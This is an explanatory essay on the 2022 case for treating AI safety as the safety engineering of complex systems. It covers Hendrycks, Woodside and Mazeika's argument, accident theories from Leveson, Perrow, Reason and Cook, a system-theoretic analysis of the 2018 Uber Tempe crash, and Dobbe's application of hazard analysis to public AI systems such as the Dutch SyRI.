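# AI Safety as the Safety Engineering of Complex Systems: The 2022 Argument, Its Sources and Its Critics

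## The argument and the machine-learning field it addressed in 2022

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, Thomas Woodside and Mantas Mazeika argued that machine-learning researchers should treat AI the way engineers treat other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries look for the many conditions that make an accident more likely and work on many of them at once, gradually reducing the risk without waiting for proof that nothing can ever fail. In the same year Roel Dobbe, who studies public uses of algorithms at Delft University of Technology, made a related argument about AI systems that governments and companies were already using.

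Both cases borrow terms from safety engineering, where some of them have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. A hazard is ordinarily any source of danger, such as a wet floor. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a stricter definition from Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) is a source for much of the argument. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident, meaning a loss, under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A railway crossing, for example, is in a hazardous state when its gates stay up as a train approaches. If a car is on the tracks, the resulting collision is the accident. The strict definition is useful in practice because the railway cannot decide when cars turn up, but it controls the gates and can design them so that they never stay up in front of a train.

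The crossing is also a small sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organizations and rules that build, run and govern it. It includes the gates and sensors, the signaller, the maintenance contractor and the rule about how often someone checks the wiring.

A complex system has many interacting parts whose collective behavior is hard to infer from studying the parts separately. In motorway traffic, for example, one driver brakes a little too hard, the driver behind brakes harder, and half a mile back the cars stop, even though nothing is blocking the road and every car works. Examining each car separately would not explain the jam. A mechanical watch also has many parts, but it is complicated rather than complex, because a watchmaker can work out from the gears what it will do.

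In writing about AI, alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A shop owner who wants satisfied customers but pays staff by the sale has a similar problem, because the staff talk customers into buying things they later return. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The usual example is an asteroid impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs. A pandemic that kills millions but leaves survivors able to rebuild is a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

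### What Hendrycks and Woodside saw in the field

In the spring of 2022, Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, and Woodside had taken leave from his undergraduate degree at Yale to work with him. They wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of posts for online forums. Machine learning had by then been booming for ten years. AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the boom, was trained on two graphics processors. The leading models of 2022 needed thousands, and they could write code, explain jokes and answer bar-exam questions. Hendrycks and Woodside thought safety research had fallen well behind, and they divided most of it into two kinds.

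The older work was mathematical. Researchers asked what would make a hypothetical future system safe in principle. Hendrycks and Woodside described many of these approaches as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the people pursuing them had not settled which questions to ask, and saw little progress in them. They also doubted the method, because deep learning (machine learning with large, many-layered neural networks) is hard to describe with the exact and general mathematics that some theorists wanted. Such research also could not easily absorb large numbers of newcomers, which was a serious defect for two people who wanted to recruit a whole field.

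Other researchers, including established safety teams in industry, ran experiments on deep-learning systems. They had concrete problems and quick feedback. Hendrycks and Woodside worried about this work's tendency to make models more capable in general. For example, training a model on its users' preferences may well make it cleverer, since users prefer clever models. Perhaps a small group can do such work without much harm, but Hendrycks and Woodside thought it unsafe to invite the wider research community to join in.

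In neither camp did they find serious attention to sociotechnical factors such as regulation, competitive pressure and the attitude to safety inside a laboratory.

This diagnosis may well have been right, but it was an insider's impression, sketched by two people with an alternative to offer and supported by little evidence. Woodside acknowledged a similar weakness elsewhere, when a reader questioned a sentence about how machine-learning researchers regarded safety and cited a 2016 survey that seemed to show more sympathy. He said the sentence rested mainly on Hendrycks's own experience among those researchers, but added that over 60% of the survey's respondents had still rated the problem a low concern for the present.

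### The documents and their readers

The argument grew out of a paper that barely hints at existential risk. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, proposed four areas of work to the wider field. Besides Hendrycks the authors were Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, and they posted the paper in September 2021. The areas were:

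- robustness, or building models that withstand attackers and freak events;
- monitoring, or detecting misuse and unexpected behavior;
- alignment, which for them meant models that represent human values and pursue them safely, although such values are hard to specify;
- systemic safety, or using machine learning against dangers in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks.

Much of the 2022 argument for starting safety work at once comes from the history of engineering. A report for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for that. Flaws also take time to surface, as when mathematicians left Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four color theorem unchallenged for years.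 Companies under competitive pressure also take shortcuts, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

The 75% figure goes back to a 1984 report on how the military acquires aircraft. An aircraft's basic design is hard to change once the factory has tooled up for it, whereas a company can retrain or replace a neural network within months. Early decisions may still matter a great deal in AI, but the aircraft figure cannot be used to estimate how much.

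The near-silence about existential risk was deliberate, as Hendrycks explained in an opinion for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research. He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and the field to take AI safety at least as seriously as nuclear power plant safety. He thought that making systems safer would require many small improvements in quick succession, more than a handful of people could supply, however pure their intentions. He also thought most academics would dismiss any agenda that concerned only AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area). So he and his coauthors left that term out, hinted at existential risk or wrote of "permanent catastrophe", and tried to win readers over with interesting problems and the prospect of prestige.

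Hendrycks and his coauthors, for example, presented anomaly detection to academics mainly as a way to warn the operators of a high-risk system and to catch novel misuse. Hendrycks told safety readers that it was indispensable for detecting engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI systems. These descriptions can both be true, but a reader who knows only the academic version will not see how much of the list Hendrycks, its lead author, chose with extinction in mind.

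Dobbe's chapter is dated January 2022 and went online in February, before its publication in an Oxford handbook on AI governance. He too built on Leveson, but his cases were present-day ones: police software that predicts crime, a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He also complained that people working on "AI Safety", as they then understood it, looked mostly inside the model and too little at how people used it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded from the same standpoint to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review. Dobbe and Hendrycks's group thus applied the same engineering tradition to rather different worries.

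Georgia Tech (2022) announced an April talk by Hendrycks offering "a pragmatic new roadmap for AI safety." On May 9, he and Woodside published the introduction to their series of posts and a second post on how the machine-learning field works. The post on complex systems followed later that month. They had planned it as a longer piece but split it, publishing a separate post on May 30 about capabilities externalities, meaning increases in general capabilities as a side effect of safety research. The fifth post, published on June 10, revisits the problems from the 2021 paper. In it, Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that much of that paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, which they included this time. They had promised a sixth post with advice on doing research, but the series page lists only five.

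Also in June, Hendrycks and Mazeika released *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which they revised until September. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. Woodside described the paper as a treatment of similar ideas for the broader machine-learning community. Its title named a subject that Hendrycks had only hinted at to that audience about nine months earlier. None of these documents has all three men as authors, though Mazeika commented on the posts and Woodside on the paper. Woodside said he wanted the posts to state the ideas clearly enough that people would have something definite to criticize.

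Teaching materials carried the argument further. Hendrycks found the 2021 paper dense for newcomers and prepared a course to expand on it. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (Woodside, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, 2022) opened the course to students with a machine-learning background that August. Hendrycks also taught a stream of SERI MATS, a training program for new safety researchers, and a participant's exercise (Kay, *SERI MATS* notes) lists the posts on complex systems and capabilities externalities as set reading. An overview of catastrophic AI risks followed in 2023. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) is for readers from any background and draws on engineering, economics, biology and philosophy as well as complex systems. The *Conclusion* to its treatment of complex systems keeps the central claim of 2022, that AI safety is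 a "wicked problem" that calls for continuing effort and that no one should expect to solve once and for all like a puzzle in mathematics.

### Three pillars

Hendrycks and Woodside rested Pragmatic AI Safety on three pillars.

Hendrycks and Woodside drew on the field's working habits, which they called machine-learning research precedents. Researchers break a distant goal into small problems that they can test, measure each contribution, spread their effort over a portfolio of topics and submit the results to anonymous reviewers. Working this way, they had built systems that could color old photographs, predict how proteins fold and beat the best human poker players. *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, the second post, argues that the field is well equipped to make progress on a goal once someone has defined it empirically, if it is also tractable and brings the right rewards. Hendrycks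 and Woodside wanted to define safety problems this way. One reader doubted an item on their list, the need for a long track record, arguing that the field also needed many new people and could not wait decades for them to earn reputations.

Another pillar was minimal capabilities externalities, meaning that researchers should show by measurement that a safety method does not also make models more capable in general. This pillar is in tension with the research precedents, because the habits that Hendrycks and Woodside admired were respected for having made models more capable. The two authors knew this, and presented the restriction as what would make it safe to bring in a large community.

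The remaining part of the argument was the sociotechnical view. Hendrycks and Woodside held that technical work alone will not prevent catastrophes, and that incentives, protocols and safety culture (an organization's or field's shared attitudes and habits toward safety) also matter. They objected in particular to safety researchers' habit of asking each other how a given project directly reduces a given risk. They thought the question was well meant but left out causes that act slowly or indirectly.

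They explicitly offered the program as a complement to existing approaches, not a replacement. A theorist could therefore accept all of it and continue proving theorems, but could not also believe that theorems are the only work worth funding.

### The argument in six premises

Neither the posts nor the paper sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Serious accidents in complex systems arise from many interacting conditions, including social and organizational ones, and seldom from a single root cause.
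2. Neural networks, the organizations that run them and the research field that produces them are complex systems, so what engineers have learned about such systems elsewhere applies to AI.
3. Indirect factors, safety culture above all, therefore affect the risk of an AI catastrophe, and improving them is worthwhile even if nobody can trace which accident the improvement prevented.
4. Risk from AI is a matter of degree. Safety measures can lower it step by step, and waiting for one complete solution is a mistake.
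5. Any single safeguard or line of research may fail, and no one knows beforehand which will, so the field should maintain several of each.
6. Machine-learning researchers can make measurable progress on safety without adding to general capabilities.

The conclusion of the 2022 argument is that the machine-learning field should treat AI safety as the safety engineering of a complex system, by working on many contributing causes and research problems at once, reducing risk in steps, and checking that its safety work does not speed up capabilities.

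Some of these premises can be false without undermining the others. If premise 6 is false, the engineering view still holds, but recruiting thousands of researchers becomes a gamble. Premise 5 depends little on complex-systems theory, since any investor who spreads money over several stocks accepts something like it. Premise 4 is the one I expect the theorists to reject.

"Get off" here means to disagree over a single point. An engineer who lowers risk in steps learns from the accidents that still happen, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

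Hendrycks and Woodside conceded part of this. They wrote that no one can run a trial of the indirect factors in premise 3, because no one could observe anything after an existential catastrophe. They instead relied on factors that had proved useful over time in similar settings. Their argument therefore depends heavily on premises 1 and 2, which require engineers to be right about why reactors and aircraft fail, and AI to resemble those technologies in the respects that matter.

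## How safety engineers explain accidents

Safety engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of events in which one problem causes another until the last causes a loss. Investigators work back to the first event, which they call the root cause, and recommend a way to keep it from happening again. Leveson, in *Safety-III* (2026), describes this as the model still behind standard safety engineering. She thinks it explains too little, and illustrates this with a real case from a hospital.

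A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The chain of events leads to the nurse, but she had never given the drug before similar operations, and leaving it out had never mattered. This operation, which was new to the hospital, required the drug, but nobody had told her. Everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not specify whose job it was to give it. The hospital had three such cases before investigators worked this out.

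The original chain was accurate, but a chain of events cannot easily include conditions such as a missing rule or an unclear record. An investigator who wants someone to blame can also stop tracing the chain as soon as it reaches a person.

In the 1990s, the British psychologist James Reason included such conditions in his Swiss cheese model, which represents an organization's safeguards as a row of cheese slices with holes in them. Some holes open briefly when a frontline worker makes a mistake, and others have been there for years because of a decision by a designer or manager. An accident happens when the holes line up and a danger passes through every slice. The model explains how a hospital or an airline can have many faults and still go for years without a disaster. It is less good at explaining why the holes appear, or why several of them open at the same time.

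### Perrow, Rasmussen and Cook

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought that accidents in some technologies would eventually happen whatever anyone did. He developed the idea after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The first fault was small, and the operators' response made sense given what they could see.

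In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that there is no time to stop and think. Perrow charted industries by both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so parts can interact unexpectedly and leave operators no time to respond. Perrow did not expect extra safety devices to solve the problem, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He called the resulting accidents normal because he thought the nature of the system makes them inevitable eventually, even if they are rare.

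Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in how organizations change. In a 1997 paper he described work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Managers push it away from the boundary where the firm goes broke, and workers push it away from the one where the effort becomes too much. Both pushes move it toward the third, beyond which accidents happen, and nobody can see exactly where that boundary is. People who skip a step to save time usually get away with it, and as Leveson points out, they then conclude that skipping it is safe.

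One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, after it had sailed with its bow doors open. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use his analysis to show how sensible decisions can combine badly. Different people had decided the ship's design, the harbor's design, how cargo and passengers were handled, and the timetable. Each decision may have been correct in its own setting, but none of them knew how their decisions would interact with the others'. Leveson and her colleagues add that in accidents of this kind, if one event had not triggered the loss, another would have. That is plausible for a ferry service under pressure, but hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the first trigger.

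Richard Cook, an anesthesiologist, put many of these ideas into a few pages called *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He wrote that complex systems always contain faults and keep running because their operators constantly adjust and improvise. No single fault is enough to bring such a system down, he argued, so it is a mistake to pick out a root cause afterwards. Hindsight also makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Cook offered these claims as a practitioner's observations, not the results of a study. Many readers have recognized their own workplaces in them, which is weak evidence that they are correct.

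### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's own explanation begins with accidents in which no component failed. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander was descending when its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal in the sensors, as they normally did. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, causing the lander to crash. The designers had failed to consider how the legs and the software would interact.

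She therefore separates reliability, the probability that a component meets its specification over time, from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable losses and depends on the surroundings. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but it is less safe in the mall. Leveson and colleagues note that nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design are calculated to be highly reliable, averaging 10,000 years between failures.

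In Leveson's view, engineers keep a system safe by controlling it. They set constraints, such as that the power must never be on while the access door is open, and accidents happen when nothing enforces them adequately. The controller may be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. It needs a way to act on the process, information about the process's current state, and a reasonably accurate picture of how the process works, called a process model. Controllers form a hierarchy, the control structure, with instructions going down and reports coming up. Many accidents begin when a controller's process model is wrong. The lander's software had registered a landing that had not happened. A health minister who receives no reports of bad water may likewise assume the water is fine.

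Control in this sense includes habits, shared values and incentives as well as orders. These all constrain what people do, and sometimes they make accidents more likely. Some agencies, for instance, have rewarded the work groups that had the fewest accidents. Staff then hid minor incidents, so nobody learned from them, and serious accidents increased. An explanation based on a chain of events would leave out the reward scheme, because it is not an event in any one accident.

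### The Tempe crash as a chain and as layers

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was traveling at about 44 mph along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

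The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not detect that she was crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an imminent collision. Uber's engineers had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers and expected the operator to handle real emergencies. Even after that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

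Described as a chain of events, the crash traces back to the operator's phone. The investigators' formal statement of probable cause also begins with the operator's failure to watch the road. This account is accurate but incomplete. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could have prevented the crash. But Uber already banned phones and punished operators who used them, which is the obvious remedy if the phone is the cause. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, retrained nine of them and fired the other nine.

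The investigators went much further than the chain, and in doing so they wrote of "layers of safety redundancy", which is close to Reason's picture. There were a good many layers, and most of them had holes:

- Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber had switched it off, to avoid possible interference between the two sets of radar. In a British test, a standard Volvo of the same model either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.
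- A second employee in the car. Uber had gone from two people to one about five months before the crash.
- Cameras facing the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.
- The company's safety management. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience of the job.
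- The state. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan for approval before they tested on its roads.

This list of repairs is far better than the one the chain of events provides, and Uber made several of them. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's automatic braking on, put two employees in each car, and used a camera system to alert operators who looked away for more than a few seconds.

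The cheese picture leaves out how safeguards can affect each other, as they did here. Volvo's braking was switched off because of Uber's radar. The software waited because a human operator was there to take over, and the operator had little reason to stay alert because the software usually worked. The NTSB's vice chairman noted that the operator had made the same trip 73 times without trouble. The investigators cite research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it seldom fails. A small improvement to the driving software might therefore have made the operator less likely to catch its failures.

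### STPA, step by step

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns Leveson's control view into a procedure, which she designed for use before anything has gone wrong. A team at Uber could have applied it in 2017 roughly as follows.

The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, which are the death or injury of anyone on the road. It then lists the hazards in Leveson's strict sense, in which crossing gates that stay up as a train approaches are a hazard. For the car, one hazard would be closing on a person without enough room left to stop. The corresponding constraint is that the car must always keep enough room to stop for anyone in its path or about to enter it. The team does not list a distracted operator at this stage because she is one possible cause of the hazard, and looking for causes too early tends to narrow the search to the familiar ones.

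Next the team draws the control structure. The software controls the brakes and steering and gets information from the radar, the cameras and a laser scanner. The operator can override the software and gets information by watching the road and listening for alerts. Supervisors control the operators through training, rules and discipline, and could learn from the camera recordings. Managers decide how many people ride in each car and which software goes into it. The state of Arizona can grant or withdraw permission to test. Even this simple diagram would have shown that very little information was reaching the supervisors, and even less was reaching the state.

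The team then considers how each control action in the drawing could produce the hazard. Dobbe lists the four possibilities from Leveson's book: a controller fails to act, takes a wrong action, acts at the wrong time, or acts for too long or stops too soon. The results for two of the car's control actions might look like this.

| Unsafe control action | The software brakes | The operator takes over |
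|---|---|---|
| Missing | It never brakes hard, because hard braking can no longer prevent the collision (happened at Tempe) | She does nothing as a person walks into the lane |
| Wrong | It brakes hard for an object that is not there, and a truck runs into the car from behind | She swerves and hits a car in the next lane |
| Badly timed | It waits one second before responding (happened at Tempe) | She starts to steer 0.02 seconds before impact (happened at Tempe) |
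| Too long or stopped too soon | It releases the brakes when the object's classification changes, although the person is still in the road | She hands back control before the person has reached the curb |

Finally, the team works out scenarios in which each unsafe action could occur. For example, the software might fail to brake for a pedestrian because its process model is wrong. The model might discard an object's path whenever the classification changes, or make no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Both were true of Uber's software in the Tempe crash. Uber knew about such pedestrians, but no one had turned the trainers' knowledge into a requirement for the software. Its operator training course used motorized dummies to imitate them, and its test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times.

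The operator might react too late because the software gave no alert when its one-second wait began, so she had to rely on her own view of the road. An operator who watched television might go uncorrected because supervisors usually looked at the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. Each scenario leads to a new requirement, such as an immediate alert, a longer memory for moving objects, or regular checks of the recordings. After the crash, Uber gave the software that longer memory, made it allow for jaywalkers and removed the wait. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software began to brake more than four seconds before impact.

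This analysis is easy to run when the investigators' report already contains the answer. A team in 2017 would have produced a much longer table, with the fatal entries among dozens of harmless ones, and STPA does not give probabilities that would help to rank them. It also leaves the hardest decision to the team, which in this case was whether to accept the one-second wait. Uber's reason for the wait was the false alarm in the table, which is a real danger. A team could have written down every entry and still judged the wait acceptable, assuming that the operator would be watching.

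Rasmussen's account fits Uber's move to one operator per car, which the table leaves out. Uber made the change because it could then put more test cars on the road, and because a new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking simpler. Nothing bad happened for months. Perrow's theory fits less well. The last 1.2 seconds were tightly coupled, but Perrow was writing about interactions that nobody could have foreseen, and the investigators thought that any company testing in a city should expect people to cross in the middle of the block.

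### The dispute over dangerous technologies

Perrow concluded from his theory that society should abandon nuclear power, because a nuclear plant would eventually have an accident that nobody could prevent and that could kill thousands. He also wanted to abandon nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies, and keep and improve the rest.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which seemed to refute him. Air traffic controllers and the crews of US aircraft carriers did dangerous, complicated work at great speed and had very few serious accidents. According to one account in *Organizing for Reliability*, the work began because scholars had assumed that organizations learn by trial and error, and were curious about groups for which "the first error was the last trial." The researchers concluded that such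 groups stay safe through their habits and organization, for example by paying close attention to small problems and letting front-line workers make decisions in a crisis.

The two sides argued for years by exchanging examples. Leveson and colleagues found this frustrating, because almost any case could be used to support either side. Perrow's side could cite plane crashes and his opponents the long decline in their number. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses with nuclear weapons, which readers can take as evidence of either luck or good safeguards.

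They argue that Perrow's chart predicts accidents poorly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He put manufacturing and mining lower on the chart, yet mines have always been dangerous, and so are many oil refineries and chemical plants. The refineries are a poor example, since Perrow gave petrochemical plants their own chapter and classed them as complex and tightly coupled. But the chart does have the weakness they describe. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

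Leveson and her colleagues also think Perrow treated coupling as a fixed property of a technology, when it is a design choice. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to notice a mistake and correct it. A nuclear reaction may be fast and hard to predict, but engineers can build quite different plants around it. This criticism seems right, at least for technologies whose designers understand them well enough to have a choice.

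Leveson and her colleagues criticize how the high-reliability researchers picked their examples. Studying only organizations with good records cannot show that their habits produced the records. The organizations were also unusual. By La Porte's own description, their members knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", and the technology changed slowly. Safety was often the purpose of the work, as it is for air traffic controllers, or it competed with few other goals, as on an aircraft carrier in peacetime, when the captain can cancel flights in bad weather. A company that has to bring out new products to survive is in a different position. Leveson and her colleagues found only one organization that had clearly managed to put safety above everything else, a US Navy program that keeps submarine hulls watertight. In 45 years the Navy had not lost a submarine in the program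 to a hull failure. But the program covers only flooding and recovery from it, and the Navy has no commercial competitors.

Even the front-line worker's freedom to act has limits. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier is allowed to call off a landing. Doing so is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic. A pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway. The pilot cannot see all the traffic, so the airport has to arrange its runways and procedures to make the maneuver safe.

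By 2026 Leveson was harsher, writing that organizations that followed high-reliability principles religiously had been involved in some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cited the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. If true, this would count heavily against the principles, but she does not show in the paper that either company had adopted them rather than just talked about them.

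Her evidence for her own approach also has gaps. She cites aviation's excellent safety record to show what a systems approach can achieve. But by her own account, most safety engineering has analyzed accidents as chains of events, and her newer methods are only now becoming the usual choice for the most complex systems. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence for careful safety engineering in general, but much weaker evidence that analyzing control structures works better than analyzing chains of events.

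### What the 2022 authors borrowed

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) draws on all of these camps, often within a single paragraph. It cites Cook when recommending a search for contributing factors instead of a root cause, and Leveson and her colleagues when objecting to the demand for a direct link between each research project and a particular failure. It cites Perrow and La Porte together for the claim that safety involves far more than fixing failures one by one. Its diagram of how an organization controls an AI system is adapted from Leveson's, as is its idea that safety belongs to the whole system and not to its parts. The contributing factors it lists, such as safety culture and pressure to produce, are familiar from this literature.

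Combining the work of Perrow, La Porte and Leveson does not weaken premise 1 of the 2022 argument. They disagreed about a great deal, but none of them thought that serious accidents usually come from one broken part or one careless person. The evidence for this shared view is mostly case histories, however. Investigators who look for lax supervision after a death will usually find some, but they would probably also find it at companies where nobody has died. The cases are good evidence that such conditions contribute to accidents, but they do not show how much each one raises the risk.

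The borrowed ideas conflict on how to make a system safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika put redundancy, the use of similar components as backups, first in their list of safe design principles. Leveson and colleagues rank it among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, and having a backup had helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. Leveson and colleagues would rather remove the hazard altogether. Hospitals, for instance, can buy medicine and oxygen tubes with incompatible connectors. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list principles that Leveson would like better, including loose coupling and giving each agent as little power as its task requires.

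They also measure progress in nines of reliability, where a 99% chance of success counts as two nines and 99.9% as three. This looks like the confusion of reliability with safety that Leveson has spent much of her career criticizing. Her objection applies fully if success means that a component, such as a filter for dangerous requests, does what its specification requires. The Mars lander's software would have scored very well by that standard. If success instead means that no catastrophe occurs, then the nines measure safety, and the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

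The sharpest conflict is with Perrow. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the concepts they present have enabled many industries to run dangerous, complex systems "without catastrophes", and one of the two books they cite for this is Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Perrow wrote it to argue that some of these systems will have catastrophes whatever their operators do. Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt his advice to keep systems loosely coupled, which Leveson also accepts. They do not discuss his other recommendation, to give up a technology whose accidents are both inevitable and intolerable.

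## Hazard analysis applied to AI systems

Dobbe leaves room for abandoning a technology, at least in some of its uses. He closes his chapter by suggesting that system safety can help people decide whether to use an AI system at all. Perrow wanted to shut down a whole industry, but Dobbe has in mind smaller decisions, such as whether a welfare office should score its clients for fraud.

The chapter takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, and Dobbe gives each one a meaning for AI.

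| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe takes from it for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the people who use the model |
| Accidents involve the entire sociotechnical system, and chains of events cannot describe them adequately | Set constraints on how the parts behave and interact, and decide who enforces each one |
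| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand and communicate risk | Write down the conditions for safe operation in a process model |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings | Keep the designers', operators' and affected people's ideas of how the system works in line with one another |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software, and the organizations it depends on, in the hazard analysis |
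| Systems tend to drift toward higher risk | Watch the system in use, through audits, investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems without fear |

He illustrates the advice about whole systems with software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust such a program until its predictions pass a statistical test of fairness. But if officers already patrol some neighborhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next version. A designer who examines only the program will probably miss this problem, but can see it coming by counting the police as part of the system.

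Dobbe uses a Tesla crash to show what he means by constraints. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S running on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the driver died. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The NTSB found that the car's design allowed drivers to disengage for long periods, and that its software could not identify a truck crossing its path. Dobbe draws two constraints from this. The car must prevent drivers from being inattentive for long, and it must either detect crossing trucks or rely on its vision system only where a mistake cannot be dangerous. These constraints are more useful than concluding that the driver should have watched the road, because someone at the company can take responsibility for each one.

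Dobbe has doubts about probability because engineers usually train models to optimize a single score. This may make dangerous outputs rarer, but it does not identify the situations in which an output would be dangerous. He would rather assume that the model will sometimes fail and check what happens when it does. This is sensible, though a team with a long list of hazards still needs some idea of which ones are likely.

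He repeats three of Leveson's design principles for supporting operators. Designers should give people more than one way to act, let them act in small steps with time to see the effect, and make mistakes visible while they can still be reversed. The Uber operator in Tempe looked up too late for any of these measures to help.

Dobbe's advice about software extends hazard analysis furthest beyond the model. Public bodies often build AI applications on services that large cloud companies design and bundle, and a department may be unable to build its own safety requirements into those services. Dobbe therefore thinks the hazard analysis should include the contracts for them.

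### Four conditions and two Dutch systems

Dobbe's main tool is the process model. Leveson's term covers only the controller's picture of the process, which Dobbe makes the last of four conditions for keeping a process safe:

- goal: the controller has objectives and safety constraints to meet and enforce;
- action: it can affect the state of the system;
- observability: it can find out that state through feedback, observation or measurement;
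- model: it has an adequate picture of the process, and a human controller also understands how the AI behaves.

A thermostat meets all four conditions if it has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer, and a rule that running the boiler warms the room. If someone moves the thermometer to a drafty hallway, the observability condition fails and the bedrooms overheat, although every part still works.

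Dobbe applies the conditions to a Dutch example in a single sentence, writing that the system informed decisions based on illegitimate inputs, without knowledge of the consequences for citizens and without safeguards. Just before this, he describes SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a court had ruled against, and then the childcare benefits scandal. These involved separate systems that were run by different authorities and failed in different ways, but a reader could easily take them for one.

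SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) belonged to the minister of social affairs and employment. According to The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), groups of public bodies could ask the minister to link their files on matters such as work, taxes, property and housing. The system then produced reports naming people to investigate for possible fraud. It grew out of earlier experiments, including one that used water consumption to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. SyRI had a specific legal basis from 2014, and the authorities launched five SyRI projects from 2015, most of them aimed at particular neighborhoods. They did not separately notify the people named in the reports, who could find out only by asking.

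Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two authors sued the state. The judges accepted that detecting fraud was a pressing social need, as OpenGlobalRights explains in *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. But in February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because SyRI's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court ruled on the law and its safeguards, and did not find that SyRI had caused the benefits scandal.

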